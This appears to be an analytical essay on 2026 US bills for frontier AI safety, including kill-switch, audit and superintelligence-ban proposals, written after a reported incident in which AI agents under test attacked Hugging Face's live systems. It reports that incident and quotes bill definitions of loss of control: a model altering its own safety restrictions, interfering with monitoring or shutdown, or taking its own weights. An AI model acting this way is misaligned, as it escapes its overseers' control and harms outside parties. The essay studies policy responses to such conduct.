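The break-in was the kind of visible event that earlier years had lacked, but it did not produce the main bills. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the two in its headline, but the copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also introduced their Frontier Act on 23 July and had published an early draft in June. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was revising a Senate bill from 2023.

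Like Kefauver's drug bill in 1962, the proposals were ready before the event that drew attention to them, a pattern Kingdon described. But Kefauver's bill became law about three months after the press reported the harm from thalidomide, while none of the AI bills had reached a vote more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. The damage at Hugging Face was to computer systems, so there were no injured children or grieving parents to speak about it. Elections were also close. The House had one week left in September before its break, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by the 16th the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut".

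Coxon's resignation seems to have moved more members than the break-in. Sources in the talks on Klobuchar's bill said the resignation was the main motive for that effort (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Although a resignation proves nothing about a model's behaviour, this one influenced members because of who was speaking, as the extinction statement of 2023 had. Members had also had the summer to absorb news of the break-in.

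Some Republicans and industry allies found the timing suspicious. Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, publicly questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and have ties to Anthropic staff. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group supporting President Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision was his own. Coordination would not cast doubt on the break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed against its own interest. Cruz himself told a television audience, "This is scary stuff," and was working with Klobuchar on her bill.

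### The Frontier Act

Obernolte, who in 2023 had been telling colleagues that red-eyed robots were not the main danger, now sponsored the most detailed federal bill on the subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers acquire more duties as they grow. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, with money counted over the previous three years:

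- Any frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks by the time of release.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a safety framework and follow it, undergo a yearly independent audit, and report catastrophic risks from its models, including those it uses only internally.
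- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, that could see its unredacted records at any time.

The verifier would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test may allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one. The developer would choose its own verifier, although Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

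A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only if the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and a company that violated it could pay up to $10 million a day.

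In exchange, developers would no longer face new state requirements for transparency, audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said this clause targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI had proposed a similar bargain in June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warned of a gap if Congress cancelled working state laws before federal standards and tests existed. The Frontier Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the Act's main rules, which is a short time because the department would first have to appoint a new under secretary and license a new profession.

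### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill is narrower. It covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, and companies that sell access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down.

Expressing the threshold in dollars has a side effect. Suppose a chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its maximum speed. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, and $100 million pays for 50 million hours:

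(1.44 × 10^18) × (5 × 10^7) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

That is a little below the Frontier Act's threshold. If the rental price fell to $1, the same money would buy 1.44 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. So as computing gets cheaper, a model of a given size could fall outside the Kill Switch Act unless officials adjusted the definition, as the bill would require them to do every year.

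The sponsors' text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions, interferes with monitoring or shutdown, or gets unauthorised access to its own weights (the learned connection strengths that make up the model). The bill counts such a scenario as a "covered incident" even if it harms nobody. It also counts unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, thresholds far lower than those in SB 53.

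After a covered incident, the homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day. At that rate, 30 days of defiance would cost $600 million, the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue.

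One of the two House bills would let the commerce secretary act before a danger materialised, while the other would let the homeland security secretary act only after an incident. The bills might conflict if both passed as introduced, because the Frontier Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

Shutdown orders and kill switches would have little effect on a model whose weights anyone can download. In an article that his office reproduces, Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges that his bill does not cover such models and calls them "a difficult problem".

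### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) "or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and one could argue that agents attacking another company's live systems have left that environment. But it does not define other structured testing, so OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence. The model was also unreleased, and the bill's duties fall on companies that offer a covered system to others. The sponsors could close most of this gap by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test.

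The Frontier Act would probably have required a report, because its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control and, in Trahan's summary, the exception for tests applies only to deception of the developer. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the secretary would have needed to find a foreseeable, material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

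In September, Klobuchar and Cruz described her bill as addressing nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible. Developers would test their models with government experts to verify that they were safe. WLRN cites a report that drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models do. An attack by unsupervised agents falls outside the bill's main subject, though government testers might have noticed beforehand what the agents could do.

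### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence.

On 23 September, Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. As most people use the word, a system that only matches humans is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. The ban would therefore cover what several companies say they are trying to build, and a court might have to decide whether it also covered models already on sale. An Associated Press story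 on the announcement, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described systems that exceed human ability but did not mention those that match it.

The second part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much closer to existential risk than the death tolls in the other bills, but it would be very hard to test for, since nobody can run the experiment. The sponsors therefore also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Officials could measure these, but they would have to decide how much is too much, since even a chatbot that bluffs at poker deceives a human.

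The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 operations. If that is right, the pause would stop the training of any new model that uses at least half of GPT-4's estimated compute.

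Current employees of AI companies signed statements of support. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

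| Bill | What it covers | When officials could act | What they could do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties for bigger developers | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend development, release or internal use for limited periods | In House committees since July; Trahan rewriting it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Systems with over $100 million of training compute, sold by companies earning $500 million from them | After an incident, including loss of control without harm | Order a slowdown or shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
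| Klobuchar's bill, with Cruz and John Thune | AI that makes nuclear or biological threats possible | During testing | Test models with developers | In negotiation in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Superintelligence, its precursors and, until rules exist, advanced AI development | Before development and before release | Refuse approval; supervise destruction of banned systems | Introduced in both chambers, in committee |

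### The case against acting

On 14 September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is a fair reason to look closely at what the companies wanted, but it doesn't answer the argument about loss of control. The companies also wanted different things. According to Khan, OpenAI's June blueprint called for a compulsory government evaluation before release, but one that could not block the release, while Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release.

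A week later Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He was thus using the word for the whole technology, which is not what the lawmakers proposing to ban superintelligence meant by it.

The argument from competition with China is strongest against a pause by one country. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the United States might lose its lead without making anyone safer. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry had objected to a domestic pause for this reason, and the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. Sanders pointed to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that week,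 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks. An agreement to limit development would go much further and would need some way to check compliance.

Competition is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report incidents or to be able to switch a system off. Both would take a company with billions in revenue little time, and Chinese developers would gain nothing if an American company failed to report that its agents had attacked someone.

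House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Senators had already been publishing frameworks for frontier models since 2023, but there was a serious case for defining terms carefully. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. She also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. A rule that depends on measuring loss of control could therefore be unenforceable for years, though a requirement for a working off switch does not depend on that research.

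Trump preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to let the government examine the hacking abilities of their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. LaCasse reports that in August the White House gave some companies an outline of the process but did not publish the details, and that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to publish them. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal and external safety audits, but the accord is voluntary, and Trump has described his approach as "self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

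### The midterms and the end of the session

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

These majorities are large, but still too small for the Democrats to legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would have to win over 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that hearings and subpoenas will come first and says comprehensive legislation may be out of reach before the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident.

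It is also unclear how much voters wanted laws on loss of control. In one exit poll, 56% called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, and Landes attributes the many local votes to restrict data centres mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. In a September AP-NORC poll that was more directly about the technology, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, although people can think that because they worry about jobs or deepfakes.

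Lieu and Bill Foster asked the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, for a House select committee on AI with the power to subpoena witnesses. In October Jeffries declined to rule it out, but by November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. The House will decide when it adopts its rules in January. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

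A select committee would give the subject its own committee in the House, which matters because responsibility for it is now divided. The Frontier Act went to two committees, including Science, Space, and Technology. That committee's likely next chair, Zoe Lofgren, objected to SB 1047 in 2024 because she thought it focused on hypothetical existential risks. She told FedScoop, in *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, that AI would be one of her legislative priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion, but did not say what kind of AI bill she wanted.

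Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. She also wanted to add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and without him the bill might lose the Republican support it needed in the Senate and at the White House.

Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair on 18 November, wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ended. Restrictions on selling chips to China were more likely to pass. After a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. As in 2022, competition with China was the quickest way to get AI measures into federal law. On 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which safety proposals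 could pass, or on whether federal rules should replace state ones.

House Democrats also tried to get information without a law. Their committee leaders asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies were free to refuse, but refusing will be harder once those members control the committees and can issue subpoenas.

### What legislators understood in 2026

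The evidence on legislators' knowledge in 2026 is indirect and is strongest for the members who wrote bills. Lieu, who in 2024 was "still gathering data", had by 2026 backed a definition of loss of control that covers a model obtaining its own weights. Trahan was drafting audit rules for AI that helps to build AI. Staff helped write these texts, but the sponsors had to defend them in public.

Much less is known about other members. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Coxon's warning was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That cannot be literally true of the Senate, where Bengio and Russell testified in 2023 and attended one of Schumer's forums. It may well be true of most of the House and of members who arrived later, in which case more of them learned about the argument from Coxon's resignation than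 from three years of hearings.

Interest had spread beyond the specialists. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Don Beyer and Moran among its chairs. It plans to assess incidents quickly and explain them to Congress. The caucus has more than two dozen of the House's 435 members, but that is fewer than the 32 who belonged to the older AI Caucus in early 2023.

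### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest rules. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, a year after those duties began. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw the model from the market, and fine a provider that refuses. Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers over models on sale in Europe are similar to those the Frontier Act would give the American commerce secretary. Its authority over a model that a company only tests internally is less certain.

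An EU amending law known as the Omnibus also postponed other parts of the Act. It moved the duties for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. For now, this reverses the Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have put duties on a start-up selling a recruitment tool but none on the developer of the language model it used. Developers of very large models must already assess and reduce systemic risks, while the start-up's duties do not apply until December 2027.

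In the United States, the binding rules on frontier safety come from the states. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. In September, Governor Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law requires a kill switch. Newsom then ordered officials to speed up arrangements for independent oversight. California has thus brought back a form of outside checking, which legislators had removed from SB 53 the year before.

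Britain has no statute on frontier AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that a British bill, like Sanders and Casar's, sought to ban superintelligence. The government's update on AI policy that month listed no bill on frontier models, more than two years after Labour promised binding rules for the companies that build them. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.
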